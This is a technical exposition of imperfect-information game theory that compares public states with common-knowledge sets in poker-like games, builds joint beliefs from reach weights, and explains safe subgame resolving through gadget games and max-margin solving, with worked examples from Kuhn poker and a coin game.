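Schmid uses a small poker game to show that common knowledge can include more than public information. The game has two players and three kinds of card, queen, king and ace, but only four deals are possible: AA, KA, KK and QQ, with player 1's card listed first. Each player sees only her own card, and both know which deals are possible.

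Suppose player 1 holds an ace. The common-knowledge set grows as follows:

1. The only deal in which player 1 has an ace is AA, so she knows the deal.
2. In AA player 2 also has an ace. He cannot rule out KA, so KA joins the set.
3. In KA player 1 would have a king. She could not rule out KK, so KK joins the set.
4. In KK player 2 would have a king, which he can hold in no other deal. Nothing more joins the set.

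If neither player holds a queen, the common-knowledge set is {AA, KA, KK}. If player 1 holds a queen, the deal must be QQ, and both players know it, so the set is {QQ}. Whether the players have queens is therefore always common knowledge between them, although nobody has announced it. The public state contains all four deals, because the only public observation is that both players have a card.

This difference matters for solving the game. The part after QQ starts from a single history, and no information set connects it to the rest, so it is a subgame even in Selten's classical sense, and one could solve it separately by backward induction. Using the public state instead keeps the four deals together.

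To illustrate how the result depends on the group, add a third player who bets like the others but receives no card. She cannot distinguish any of the deals, so her information set contains all four:

| Group | Common-knowledge sets after the deal |
|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | {AA, KA, KK} and {QQ} |
| Players 1, 2 and 3 | {AA, KA, KK, QQ} |

If players 1 and 2 hold queens, the deal is still common knowledge between them, but they can no longer ignore the other deals. Player 3's response to a bet depends on how players 1 and 2 would have bet with kings and aces, so the best play after QQ depends on play after the other three deals.

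Now suppose that the rules also require the dealer to whisper to player 3 whether the others have queens. This splits both her information set and the group's common-knowledge set into {AA, KA, KK} and {QQ}. All three players then have common knowledge of whether players 1 and 2 have queens, although each of them learned it privately. The public state still contains all four deals.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a public state as the information set of an external player who makes no private observations. If such an onlooker joined the group, her information set would link all the histories in the public state, and the common-knowledge set would be exactly the public state. The full public state is necessary when a real player is in this position, as the cardless player 3 is before the whispering.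 If the onlooker is imaginary, as in Schmid's two-player game, nobody's play depends on her beliefs, and the public state may be larger than necessary.

### Public partitions

Researchers used public states before there was a model with public observations. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define them directly on the game tree. They call a division of the histories into groups a public partition if it meets three conditions:

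- Histories in the same information set are always in the same group.
- Histories in different groups never have continuations in the same group, so the groups form a tree.
- No group contains both finished and unfinished histories.

They also describe a public state informally as all the information that both players know, and treat this as equivalent to the view of an observer with no private information. The two differ at the deal KJ in two-player Kuhn poker, where player 1 has the king and player 2 has the jack. Both players know that player 2 does not have the king, but the observer does not know this.

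Many partitions can satisfy such conditions. Šustr and colleagues use a similar definition without the third condition and show that the common-knowledge sets form the finest such partition. Any group in a public partition consists of whole information sets, so it cannot be smaller than a common-knowledge set. The common-knowledge sets also form a tree, because players who cannot tell two histories apart now could not tell the earlier stages of those histories apart either.

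At the other extreme, Šustr and colleagues note that their definition allows a single public state containing every history. This is correct but useless, since it leaves the whole game to solve at once. *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022) mentions a division that is hardly better, which separates the root and puts everything else in one subgame. The definition does not identify a sensible partition between these extremes, whereas in a factored-observation game the public observations determine the partition.

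### What the classical tree leaves out

The classical extensive form contains no public observations, and one cannot always work out what was public from the acting players' information sets.

Suppose chance tosses a coin. Player 1 sees the result and makes a bet, and then player 2, who knows both the result and the bet, responds. In the open version, the coin lands on the table in front of both players. In the secret version, player 1 looks at it alone and shows it to player 2 only after betting. Each player knows the result by the time she acts, so the two versions have the same classical tree and classical information sets. But while player 1 is choosing her bet, the open version has two public states, heads and tails, and the secret version has only one.

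Kovařík and colleagues describe how any factored-observation game can be unrolled into a tree that has a public partition and information sets for every player at every history. Deleting the partition and the information sets of players who are not acting leaves a classical game. Different games can become identical after this deletion, as the two coin games do, so no procedure can reverse it in general.

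One can still try to reconstruct the missing information, for example with the augmented information sets of Burch and colleagues, which group histories by the turns a player has had and the actions she took. In limit Texas hold'em this produces the five public states mentioned earlier, where one would expect 12. The reason becomes clear if one follows a hand in which both players only check or call. The game has four betting rounds, each with a deal of cards and one action by each player, which makes 12 moments. Player 1 acts first in the opening round and player 2 acts first in the later ones. A player's record does not change while she waits for her next turn, so her augmented set joins all the moments in between. Merging the sets that overlap gives this:

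| Reconstructed public state | Moments it contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | deal of the private cards, player 1's first action |
| 2 | player 2's first action, deal of three shared cards, player 2's second action |
| 3 | player 1's second action, deal of the fourth shared card, player 2's third action |
| 4 | player 1's third action, deal of the fifth shared card, player 2's fourth action |
| 5 | player 1's fourth action |

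Everyone at the table sees the shared cards, yet each deal of shared cards falls in the middle of a reconstructed public state. Programmers avoid this problem by writing poker's natural public states into their code. As one of the paper's authors admits from experience, the algorithm then uses different public states from the formal analysis that is supposed to justify it.

A better reconstruction rule would not solve the problem for all games, because games differ in how players get information. In battleships, each move reveals something to everybody. Players learn mainly from their own moves in some exploration games and mainly from other players' moves in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

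### Games that a clock would spoil

The first four reconstructed states in the hold'em table also have the defect of being thick, which means that each contains both a history and a continuation of it. A single play of the game can pass through several histories in a thick state, so adding up the probabilities of all these histories would count that play more than once. Šustr and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of only the earliest histories in each state.

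A factored-observation game has no thick public states. Every player receives an observation at every step, even if it reveals only that a step has taken place, so every player can count the steps. This also rules out some classical games. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) gives an example in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she was first and gets one unit if she is right. Under the game's information sets, she cannot tell whether she was first, so she expects half a unit whatever she guesses. But if the organiser asks one player at one o'clock and the other at two, a player with a watch can tell whether she was first.

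No other fixed schedule works either. A timing gives each history a number at least one higher than that of the history before it. The timing is exact if all histories in an information set have the same number, so that the time reveals nothing. A game is timeable if it has an exact timing. The guessing game is not timeable because player 1's information set would need an earlier time than player 2's if the coin shows heads, and a later one if it shows tails. A quick way to test any game is to shrink each information set to a single point, keep the arrows from earlier moves to later ones, and look for a loop. The game is timeable exactly when there is no loop.

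The organiser can come close by choosing the times at random. She picks a whole number *i* from 1 to *N* − 1, then asks one player at time *i* and the other at time *i* + 1. A player learns something only if she is asked at time 1 or time *N*, so with *N* = 100 neither player learns anything in 97 of the 99 cases. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that one can approximate every game this way. For some games, however, the time required grows as a tower of exponentials whose height is proportional to the number of players, so the method is impossible in practice.

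Kovařík and colleagues show that factored-observation games correspond to the timeable classical games with perfect recall. They consider this restriction harmless because no game played in the real world can violate it. That seems right for the guessing game, but the claim needs more care in phantom games, such as versions of chess in which players do not see their opponent's moves. Šustr and colleagues note that a player may learn that it is her turn without learning how many illegal moves her opponent tried first. If she could count the steps in the model, she would learn that number. If the number of attempts is limited, the modeller can hide how many were made by adding dummy steps until every turn has the same length. This at most squares the number of histories. If there is no limit, the game is not timeable and the model does not cover it.

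### Information that only some players share

With three or more players, information can be public among only some of them. In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everybody's cards except her own. In a three-player game, players 1 and 2 both see player 3's cards, and each sees that the other can see them. The cards are public between these two but unknown to player 3. The standard model has no category for this, so it has to treat the cards as separate private observations by players 1 and 2, which hides that they share this information.

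Kovařík and colleagues suggest an extension with a separate observation $\mathcal{O}_P$ for every group $P$ of players. Each player receives the observations of all the groups she belongs to, each labelled with its group. Three players form seven groups: three single players, three pairs and all three together. The standard model has observations only for the single players and for all three together. In three-player Hanabi, the extension's observation for the pair of players 1 and 2 would include player 3's cards.

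The observations that two players have in common define a public state for that pair, which can be much smaller than the public state for all players. Players 1 and 2 could use theirs to coordinate. But the pair's public states cannot divide the three-player game, because Player 3 does not know her own cards, so her information sets connect histories that the other two can tell apart. The same problem arises in the four-deal game with a cardless player.

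### Choosing between the two

Public sets and common-knowledge sets both divide a game correctly, since neither splits an information set. Schmid notes that his results on public subgames also hold for subgames built from common-knowledge sets. Public sets are more convenient to work with but can be larger.

Public states are convenient because the game's rules define them, so a program only has to record what everybody observed. To find a common-knowledge set, it has to know which histories are possible and follow the chains between them, which can take a lot of computation. Kovařík and colleagues add that an agent that has no model of the game and learns only from its observations cannot identify a common-knowledge set smaller than the public state. In the four-deal game, such an agent could hold a queen and have no way of knowing that its opponent must hold one too.

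The public tree also saves work in other calculations. Johanson and colleagues wanted to find out how much a strategy for two-player limit hold'em could lose against the best possible opponent. Visiting every state of the game would have taken ten years at three billion states per second. But at each public state, where a player has up to 1,326 possible hands, the program can look up the probabilities of the opponent's hands once and use them for all of the player's hands. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this alone may have made the calculation 110 times faster. With this and other shortcuts, they measured the worst-case performance of more than three dozen strategies.

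Poker is an unusually favourable case. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fast Algorithms for Poker Require Modelling it as a Sequential Bayesian Game* that the players receive all their hidden information at the start and that every later event is public. The hidden information also never affects which actions are legal. Liar's dice, in which players roll dice secretly and then bid on them in turn, has the same structure. In games like these, the common-knowledge set is smaller than the public state only if the possible deals can be split into groups so that no player could hold the same cards in two of them. The four-deal game was built to have this property, but ordinary poker lacks it. In all of Schmid's main example games, the two sets are identical. This may be why Kubíček and colleagues use the name "common-knowledge subgame solving" for methods that consider all the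 histories in a public state.

The case for common-knowledge sets is that finer partitions give smaller subgames, which are easier to solve. This matters most when the rules make little public but the players can infer a lot. In dark chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Suppose a white rook and a black rook face each other along an open file. Each player sees the opponent's rook and knows that the opponent sees theirs. The position of the two rooks is common knowledge, although nobody has announced it. If the model's public observations omit such facts, each public state includes positions that both players can easily rule out.

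A modeller can sometimes get both advantages by adding the inferred facts to the public observations. In the two-player version of the four-deal game, the dealer could announce whether the players have queens. They already know this, so their information sets stay the same, but the public state splits into {AA, KA, KK} and {QQ}. If the cardless third player were at the table, she would learn something new from the announcement, which would change the game.

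## Public subgames and the beliefs needed to solve them

A public subgame consists of all the histories in a public state and all the histories that can follow them. In three-player Kuhn poker, one public subgame starts when player 1 opens with a bet. Player 2 then calls or folds, followed by player 3. Each of the 24 deals contributes seven histories (the bet, two after player 2's decision and four end points), which makes 168. Another public subgame starts when player 1 checks, and it has 408 histories. The remaining 25 histories are the root and the 24 deals, after which player 1 acts first. They form the trunk, the part of the game outside these two subgames.

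The rules determine which histories a public subgame contains, but the probabilities of those histories depend on how everybody has played so far. Even a player who knows these probabilities may be unable to work out her best strategy from the subgame alone, because that strategy can depend on payoffs in other parts of the game.

### Three wordings of the definition

Burch and colleagues define a subgame as a forest that, for every history it contains, also contains everything that can follow that history and every history that some player cannot tell apart from it. A subgame can have more than one starting point. In Kuhn poker, for example, everything after player 1 opens with a bet and everything after player 1 checks and player 2 bets would together count as one subgame.

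Šustr and colleagues instead start from a public partition and define a subgame as one of its public states plus everything that follows that state. If the partition consists of the common-knowledge sets, these are the smallest subgames that Burch and colleagues' definition allows, and all the larger ones are collections of them. In the factored-observation model of Kovařík and colleagues, a subgame contains every history whose public observations begin with a given sequence.

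The two-player game with four possible deals, AA, KA, KK and QQ, shows how the wordings differ. Suppose that the players' information sets record their cards as soon as they see them, and that both players hold queens:

| Definition | Subgame that starts after the deal and contains QQ |
|---|---|
| Burch and colleagues | everything after QQ, with or without other subgames |
| Šustr and colleagues | everything after QQ, or everything after all four deals, depending on the partition |
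| Kovařík and colleagues | everything after all four deals |

It is enough to look for indistinguishable histories at the start of a public subgame, since Schmid proves that later positions add no new ones. Two histories in the same later public state share all their public observations, including the early ones, so both passed through the public state where the subgame starts.

### What crosses the boundary

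The six deals that player 1 thinks possible cannot form a subgame, because the other players' information sets extend beyond them. If she holds the 1 and bets, for example, player 2 cannot tell the deal 132 from 431, where player 1 has the 4, and so must use the same strategy at both.

No information set lies partly inside a public subgame and partly outside it, so each player can choose her strategy inside the subgame without changing what she does anywhere else. Li and Huang require this property for games with any number of players, and note that it holds automatically when one cuts the game at public states.

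Let $E$ be the set of histories at which the subgame $S$ starts. Player $i$'s expected payoff in the whole game is

$$u_i = \sum_{z \notin S} \pi(z)\,u_i(z) \;+\; \sum_{h \in E} \pi(h)\,v_i(h),$$

where $z$ runs over the end points outside $S$, and $v_i(h)$ is the payoff that player $i$ can expect once play has reached $h$. The reach probability $\pi(h)$ depends only on chance and on decisions before the subgame. Play never leaves the subgame after entering it, so $v_i(h)$ depends only on chance and on decisions inside. The first sum does not depend on decisions inside at all. Probabilities go into the subgame and values come out, and nothing else connects it to the rest of the game.

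In Kuhn poker, only player 1 acts before the opening-bet subgame, so solving it requires just four probabilities, one for how often she bets with each card. To decide how to open, she needs only her expected payoff from betting with each card. These four payoffs summarise all 168 histories.

### Ranges and the joint belief

Before one can solve a subgame, one needs a probability for each history at which it may start. These probabilities make up the joint belief at the public state $s$, which is proportional to the reach probability of each history:

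$$P(h \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_c(h)\,\pi_1(h)\,\pi_2(h)\cdots\pi_n(h).$$

Each player's factor is her reach weight. Rescaling the products so that they sum to one over all histories in $s$ gives a joint belief. A player's range is the distribution over her private information that follows from this belief. The public state and all players' ranges form a public belief state.

Suppose player 1 always bets the 4, bets the 1 one time in three and never bets the 2 or the 3. After she bets, the joint belief is:

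| Player 1's card | Number of deals | Chance × reach weights | Probability of each deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1/24 × 1 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 6 | 1/24 × 1/3 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| 2 or 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1's range is therefore 3/4 on the 4 and 1/4 on the 1. Player 2 has not acted, so her reach weight is 1 whatever she holds, but the bet still changes her range. She can have the 4 only if player 1 has the 1, which has probability 1/4. In that case the 4 is equally likely to be with player 2, with player 3 or face down on the table, so player 2 holds it with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The same reasoning gives the rest of her range:

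| Player 2's card | Probability in her range | Her own estimate that player 1 has the 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 0 |

The last column uses player 2's card as well as the public information. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls this kind of estimate a private belief, to distinguish it from the public belief that all players share.

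The players' cards are correlated even though the players choose their actions independently. Each strategy contributes a separate factor to the joint belief, but chance's factor does not split into one part per player, because all the cards come from one deck. For example, players 1 and 2 cannot both hold the 4, but multiplying their ranges would give this a probability of 3/4 × 1/12 = 1/16. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses an example in which two players each roll one visible and one hidden die. If these players went on to bet, their hidden dice would stay independent, because chance's factor would be a product with one part for each die.

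With three players, this correlation means that one opponent's action can reveal something about the other's card. Suppose player 3 holds the 3 when player 1 bets. She thinks that player 1 has the 1, and is therefore bluffing, with probability 1/4. Everybody knows that player 2 calls with the 4 and folds everything else, so when player 2 folds, player 3 can rule out the deal 143, one of the two in which player 1 was bluffing. The probability of a bluff falls to 1/7. Player 3 faces the same payoffs as player 1 did with the 3 in the earlier example, so she should call only if that probability is above 1/5. She would have called after the bet alone, but after player 2's fold she should fold too. The probability of the 4 in player 1's range also rises, from 3/4 to 9/11, although player 1 has done nothing since her bet.

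The joint belief must be built from the reach weights, not the ranges. The ranges already include the effect of the shared deck, so multiplying them by the deal probabilities would count it twice. After player 1's bet, this mistake would assign probability 5/6 to her holding the 4, instead of 3/4. The mistake is easy to make because some papers, including the one by Kovařík and colleagues, use "range" to mean the reach weights.

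Reach weights also take much less memory than a list of probabilities for all histories. At the start of a two-player hand of Texas hold'em, each player may hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so 2,652 reach weights are enough. Schmid estimates that this is more than 100 times smaller than the number of histories. If one counts which player holds which pair, there are 1,624,350 histories, about 600 times the number of weights. With three players, 3,978 weights replace about 1.8 billion probabilities.

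### Making the subgame a game of its own

Kovařík and colleagues turn a public belief state into a complete game by adding a new first step in which no player acts:

1. Chance draws one history from the joint belief.
2. Each player privately receives the information she would have at that history, along with any rewards she would have collected on the way.
3. Everybody sees the public state and the ranges.
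4. Play continues under the original rules.

In the subgame for the opening bet in Kuhn poker, chance first deals the cards. Each deal that gives player 1 the 4 has probability 1/8, and each deal that gives her the 1 has probability 1/24. Chance then announces that player 1 has bet, and player 2 moves.

The public observation includes the ranges because CFR would otherwise use the wrong weights. In the new game, chance makes decisions that the players originally made, but counterfactual values treat a player's own probabilities differently from those of chance. The ranges identify how much each player contributed to the probabilities now assigned to chance. Kovařík and colleagues admit that this solution seems somewhat unprincipled and invite better suggestions.

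If the strategies never lead to the public state, all the weights are zero and the formula gives no belief. One can still choose ranges and solve the resulting game, but the strategies do not determine which ranges are right.

### A coin game in which correct beliefs are not enough

If an equilibrium of the whole game reaches a subgame with positive probability, the part played in that subgame is also an equilibrium of the standalone game built from the beliefs the equilibrium produces there. Otherwise some player could gain by changing her strategy only in that subgame. But an equilibrium of the standalone game need not be part of an equilibrium of the whole game, as Brown and Sandholm show with a two-player coin game.

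A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. She either sells the coin or plays. If she plays, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 receives the following amounts in dollars, and player 2 pays them:

| Coin | Player 1 sells | She plays, he guesses heads | She plays, he guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | −1 | 1 |
| Tails | −0.50 | 1 | −1 |

If selling leads to a further subgame, the amounts in the column for selling are that subgame's expected values. Player 2 may also forfeit instead of guessing, but he never should, because forfeiting gives player 1 a dollar.

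Let $q$ be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. Player 1 then expects $1-2q$ from playing with heads and $2q-1$ from playing with tails. If she picks the better option for each side of the coin, her average payoff is

$$\tfrac12\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\,1-2q\right)+\tfrac12\max\!\left(-\tfrac12,\,2q-1\right)=\left|\,q-\tfrac14\,\right|.$$

If player 2 always guesses heads, she can lose an average of 75 cents a round. If she always guesses tails, she can lose 25 cents. She can also lose 25 cents by guessing at even odds, because player 1 can sell with heads and play with tails. Only guessing heads with probability $q = 1/4$ holds player 1 to an average of zero, which player 1 can guarantee by always selling.

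In equilibrium, player 1 plays equally often with heads and with tails, so when she plays, player 2 should believe that each side has probability 1/2. In the standalone game built from this correct belief, he breaks even on average whatever he guesses, so every value of $q$ is part of an equilibrium, not just 1/4.

Suppose we swap the two selling prices, so that player 1 gets 50 cents for tails and pays 50 cents to get rid of heads. Player 2 should now guess heads with probability 3/4. The subgame after player 1 plays, its payoffs and the correct beliefs are all unchanged. Since the correct strategy differs between the two versions while the public belief state is the same, no method that uses only the public belief state can be right in both.

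The same problem arises even when all the payoffs lie inside the subgame. In rock-paper-scissors, Burch and colleagues place player 1's secret choice in the trunk and player 2's reply in the subgame. If player 1 chooses each option with probability 1/3, every reply has an expected payoff of zero, so player 2 might play rock every time. He would then lose every round if player 1 switched to paper. Solving the subgame on its own treats player 1's probabilities as fixed, but in the real game she can change them in response to how player 2 plays.

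### Independent values and dependent strategies

The public belief state is thus enough to compute the value of a public subgame independently of the rest of the game, but not to find a strategy that is safe against an opponent who may have played earlier moves differently than those beliefs assume.

The coin game shows how useful the values are by themselves. If the coin is heads with probability $x$ when player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the more likely side, and the subgame is worth $-|2x-1|$ to her. Suppose she plays with probability $p_H$ on heads and $p_T$ on tails. Adding her expected income from selling, she gets

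$$\tfrac14\,(p_T-p_H)-\tfrac12\,|p_H-p_T|$$

in the whole game. This is never above zero, and it equals zero exactly when $p_H = p_T$. Player 1 can therefore find all her optimal strategies for the trunk without knowing how player 2 will guess. But this calculation does not tell player 2 that he should guess heads one time in four.

Burch and colleagues use values in this way in CFR-D, a version of CFR for games too large to fit in memory. In each round, the program computes the ranges at the end of the trunk, solves each subgame for those ranges, passes the counterfactual values back to the trunk and deletes the subgame strategies. It ends up with a good strategy for the trunk and none for the subgames. Kovařík and colleagues say the strict term for such a subgame is a "value-solving" subgame, since its purpose is not to recover an optimal strategy.

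The value depends on the public belief state, not on the public state alone. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. Player 1 should choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each, and scissors with probability 0.2. At this equilibrium, all three choices are worth zero to her. A program that searched one move ahead, as chess programs do, and gave each choice its equilibrium value would get three zeros and could not find the right probabilities from them. It must also take into account how the value of a choice changes with the probability of making it.

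In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value for each player, but the values for each piece of private information may not be unique. Schmid shows this with ordinary rock-paper-scissors. When player 1's range is uniform, the subgame is worth zero, but her choices of rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, 1 and −1 if player 2 replies with rock, and −1, 0 and 1 if player 2 replies with paper. A tiny increase in the probability of rock makes paper the only best reply, so the individual values can jump while the value of the subgame barely changes. With three or more players, even the overall value may not be unique, as the equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker show.

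### Why everybody must know the strategies

The joint belief contains every player's reach weights, so calculating it requires every player's strategy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a three-card poker hand after the first player has checked. The public belief state consists of the word "check" and two distributions over the cards, calculated from the known strategies with Bayes' rule.

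Brown and colleagues explain the assumption by imagining a game in which two players each hold one of 52 cards, which only a referee can see. On her turn, a player announces a prescription, which gives her probabilities of folding, calling and raising with every possible card, 156 numbers in all. The referee checks her actual card and draws an action using the probabilities she announced for it. Both players can then update the same 104 probabilities, 52 for each hand. This game has no private information, but it is strategically identical to the ordinary game as long as the players' strategies in the ordinary game are common knowledge.

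They justify this assumption by arguing that an opponent who plays often enough would eventually work out the strategy. When a program plays against itself, the assumption holds by construction. It does not hold against a stranger, because the program can observe the stranger's actions but not the probabilities with which the stranger chooses them.

In the Kuhn poker example, player 3 holds the 3 and folds because the probability of a bluff is only 1/7. If player 1 has in fact been betting the 1 every time, player 3 sees the same bet and the same fold by player 2, but the probability of a bluff is 1/3. She would then lose a third of a chip on average by calling, compared with a whole chip by folding.

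The strategies must also be common knowledge, not just known to each player privately. Suppose both opponents know how often player 1 bluffs, but player 2 thinks player 3 believes that player 1 bets only with the 4. Player 2's beliefs about the cards are correct, but she will expect player 3 to fold too often. To predict the calls, she needs to know what player 3 believes, player 3 needs to know what player 2 believes about her, and so on. The common-knowledge set ends this regress when the players work out which deals are possible, but they need common knowledge of the strategies to agree on how likely each deal is.

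In 1995 the economists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger found a related difference between games with two players and games with more, which *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) summarises. If two players know each other's payoffs and expectations, and know that they are both rational, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, two of them may expect different things of a third, and a player may expect her opponents' actions to be correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger's result for this case therefore assumes that the players have the same prior probabilities and that their expectations are common knowledge.

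Some models, such as the one in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, avoid the problem by assuming that beliefs do not depend on strategies. This assumption does not hold in poker, where a bet is informative because players bet with some cards more often than with others. If player 1 bet with every card, her bet would leave all four cards equally likely.

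Another option is to guess the strategies. A program can assume that everybody has so far followed its blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that it computed in advance, and solve the subgame with the resulting beliefs. Kubíček and colleagues describe this method, which is known as unsafe subgame solving. Brown and Sandholm apply it to the coin game with a poor blueprint, in which player 1 plays three-quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half the time when it is tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. Under this blueprint, the coin is heads with probability 3/5 when player 1 plays, so the program's new strategy for player 2 is always to guess heads. Player 1 can then make 75 cents a round by playing only with tails. She could have made at most 50 cents against the original blueprint, so the new strategy is worse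 in the worst case even though it no longer forfeits.

A better blueprint does not remove the danger. In the rock-paper-scissors game with double stakes, Brown and colleagues consider a program that has computed player 1's strategy almost perfectly, as 0.4001 rock, 0.3999 paper and 0.2 scissors. Always playing paper is then a best reply, with an expected gain of 0.0001 points, but an opponent who knows the program will do this can play scissors and win two points every time. Kubíček and colleagues note that unsafe solving still often does well in practice. However, it has no guarantee. Methods for two opposed players obtain one from gadget games that let the opponent choose again how to enter the subgame.

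## Solving a public subgame safely with two opposed players

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy is how much a best-responding opponent gains over the value of the game. In resolving, a player follows a blueprint strategy until play reaches a public subgame, then computes and uses a new strategy for that subgame. Resolving is safe if the combined strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so a safe strategy can still win less than an unsafe one against a particular opponent.

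The resolver is the player who computes the new strategy. In the coin game, the resolver is player 2, who guesses how the coin landed. The opponent is player 1, who sees how it landed and decides whether to sell or play.

### CFR-D

Safe resolving began as one half of CFR-D, an algorithm by Burch and colleagues that runs CFR in the trunk and solves the subgames again in every round. This works because CFR needs only the counterfactual values at the edge of the trunk, however they are computed. CFR-D deletes the subgame strategies but keeps a running average of these values.

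The subgame solution has to be good even at information sets that a player's current trunk strategy never reaches, because the values there determine whether she would gain by changing her strategy to reach them.

After $T$ rounds, each player's average regret is at most

$$\Delta\,|\mathcal{I}_{\text{trunk}}|\sqrt{A/T} \;+\; N\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest difference between two payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_{\text{trunk}}|$ the number of information sets in the trunk, $A$ the largest number of actions at any of them, $N$ the number of information sets at which subgames start, and $\varepsilon$ the error of the subgame solutions at each of these. More rounds shrink the first term but not the second, so inaccurate subgame solutions limit the accuracy of the trunk.

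The method saves memory but takes more time. Burch and colleagues calculate that CFR-D could solve two-player limit hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes, whereas a complete strategy would take over 200 terabytes. But reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds in the trunk, and each trunk round needs about as many rounds in every subgame. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as much work, compared with four times for ordinary CFR.

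Because CFR-D keeps no subgame strategies, the program has to rebuild one from the average values when play reaches a subgame.

### The resolving gadget

Burch and colleagues do this with a gadget game, which adds one choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame:

1. Chance draws a starting history, with a probability proportional to chance's and the resolver's reach weights. The opponent's reach weight is left out.
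2. The opponent sees the private information she would have at that history, and either exits or enters.
3. If she exits, the game ends and she receives an exit payoff. This is what she would earn from her information set by playing a best response to the resolver's blueprint.
4. If she enters, play continues under the original rules.

The resolver keeps his own strategy from the solution and discards the opponent's. Unsafe solving assumes that the opponent's range is known. In the gadget game, the opponent forms a new range by deciding which private information to enter the subgame with.

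Suppose player 2 in the coin game once had the optimal strategy, which guesses heads one time in four, but stored only the exit payoffs. Against that strategy, player 1 earns 0.5 dollars by playing with heads and −0.5 by playing with tails, so these are her exit payoffs. Let $q$ be the probability of guessing heads in the new strategy. Entering must not pay her more than exiting, for either side of the coin:

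$$1-2q \le 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2q-1 \le -0.5.$$

The first condition requires $q$ to be at least 1/4 and the second requires it to be at most 1/4, so player 2 must guess heads with probability exactly 1/4. If he ever forfeited, he would break one of the conditions.

The correct belief about the coin allowed every value of $q$. The exit payoffs determine $q$ because here they equal the prices at which player 1 could have sold the coin. Swapping the prices swaps the exit payoffs, and the same reasoning then gives $q = 3/4$. In rock-paper-scissors, all three exit payoffs are zero at equilibrium, and only replying with each option with probability 1/3 keeps the opponent from gaining.

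### Why the result is safe

The proof by Burch and colleagues relies on there being two players with opposed interests at several points. One can set it out as follows:

1. **The exit payoffs do not depend on how the opponent has played.** A counterfactual value leaves out her own earlier probabilities. With two players, the remaining factors belong to chance and to the resolver, who knows both. One number for each of the opponent's information sets therefore summarises everything about the trunk that the resolver needs, apart from his own range. A second opponent would bring unknown probabilities of her own into the weights.
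2. **The gadget game has a single value, and it equals the average exit payoff.** The opponent can secure this average by always exiting. The resolver can hold her to it by playing his blueprint. Because the game is zero-sum, no equilibrium can give her more or less.
3. **The resolver can use his half of any equilibrium.** In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable: each one guarantees the value against everything the other player might do. The resolver does not have to know which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.
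4. **Entering is worth no more than exiting at any information set.** Otherwise she could enter there, exit everywhere else and earn more than the value of the gadget game.
5. **Her best response to the whole strategy earns no more than before.** Work backwards from the subgame to the root. Where she moves, her value is the highest value among her actions. Elsewhere it is an average, with weights that have not changed because the resolver kept his trunk strategy. If no value at the start of the subgame has gone up, no earlier value can go up.
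6. **The resolver's worst case is no worse.** Her gain is his loss, and the value of the whole game is a fixed number, so his exploitability has not increased. In a general-sum game, holding down her payoff would not protect his.

The fifth step also works if the resolver recomputes many separate subgames, as long as the opponent's value does not rise at the start of any of them. This matters because a program that resolves whichever subgame it reaches in effect uses a strategy that resolves them all.

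The argument assumes an exact solution. If the original strategy leaves the opponent a regret of up to $\varepsilon_S$ at each of the $n$ information sets where she can enter the subgame, and the solution of the gadget game has an error of $\varepsilon_R$, exploitability rises by at most $(n-1)\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_R$. Burch and colleagues tested this on two-player Leduc hold'em. They took a nearly exact equilibrium, deleted everything after the first betting round and rebuilt the five subgames from the stored values. The error kept shrinking as they ran more iterations on the gadget games, whereas with unsafe solving, exploitability levelled off at around 0.08 chips per hand.

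### Margins and gifts

A safe strategy need not be a good one. For example, in the poor blueprint for the coin game, player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. Player 1's exit payoffs are then 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. Any strategy that guesses heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time satisfies both conditions. The blueprint does too, so resolving may return it unchanged, and player 2 would still forfeit a quarter of the time.

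Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, proposed max-margin solving to force an improvement where one is possible. The margin at one of the opponent's information sets $I$ is the amount by which the new strategy lowers her best-response value there. Max-margin solving makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

$$\max_{\sigma'}\;\min_{I}\;\bigl[\,v^{\sigma}(I)-v^{\sigma'}(I)\,\bigr],$$

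where $\sigma$ is the blueprint, $\sigma'$ the new strategy, and $v$ the opponent's best-response value against each. In the corresponding gadget game, the opponent cannot exit. She chooses the information set at which to start, and every payoff is reduced by the old exit payoff there. If every best response of hers reaches the subgame through an information set with a positive margin, exploitability falls.

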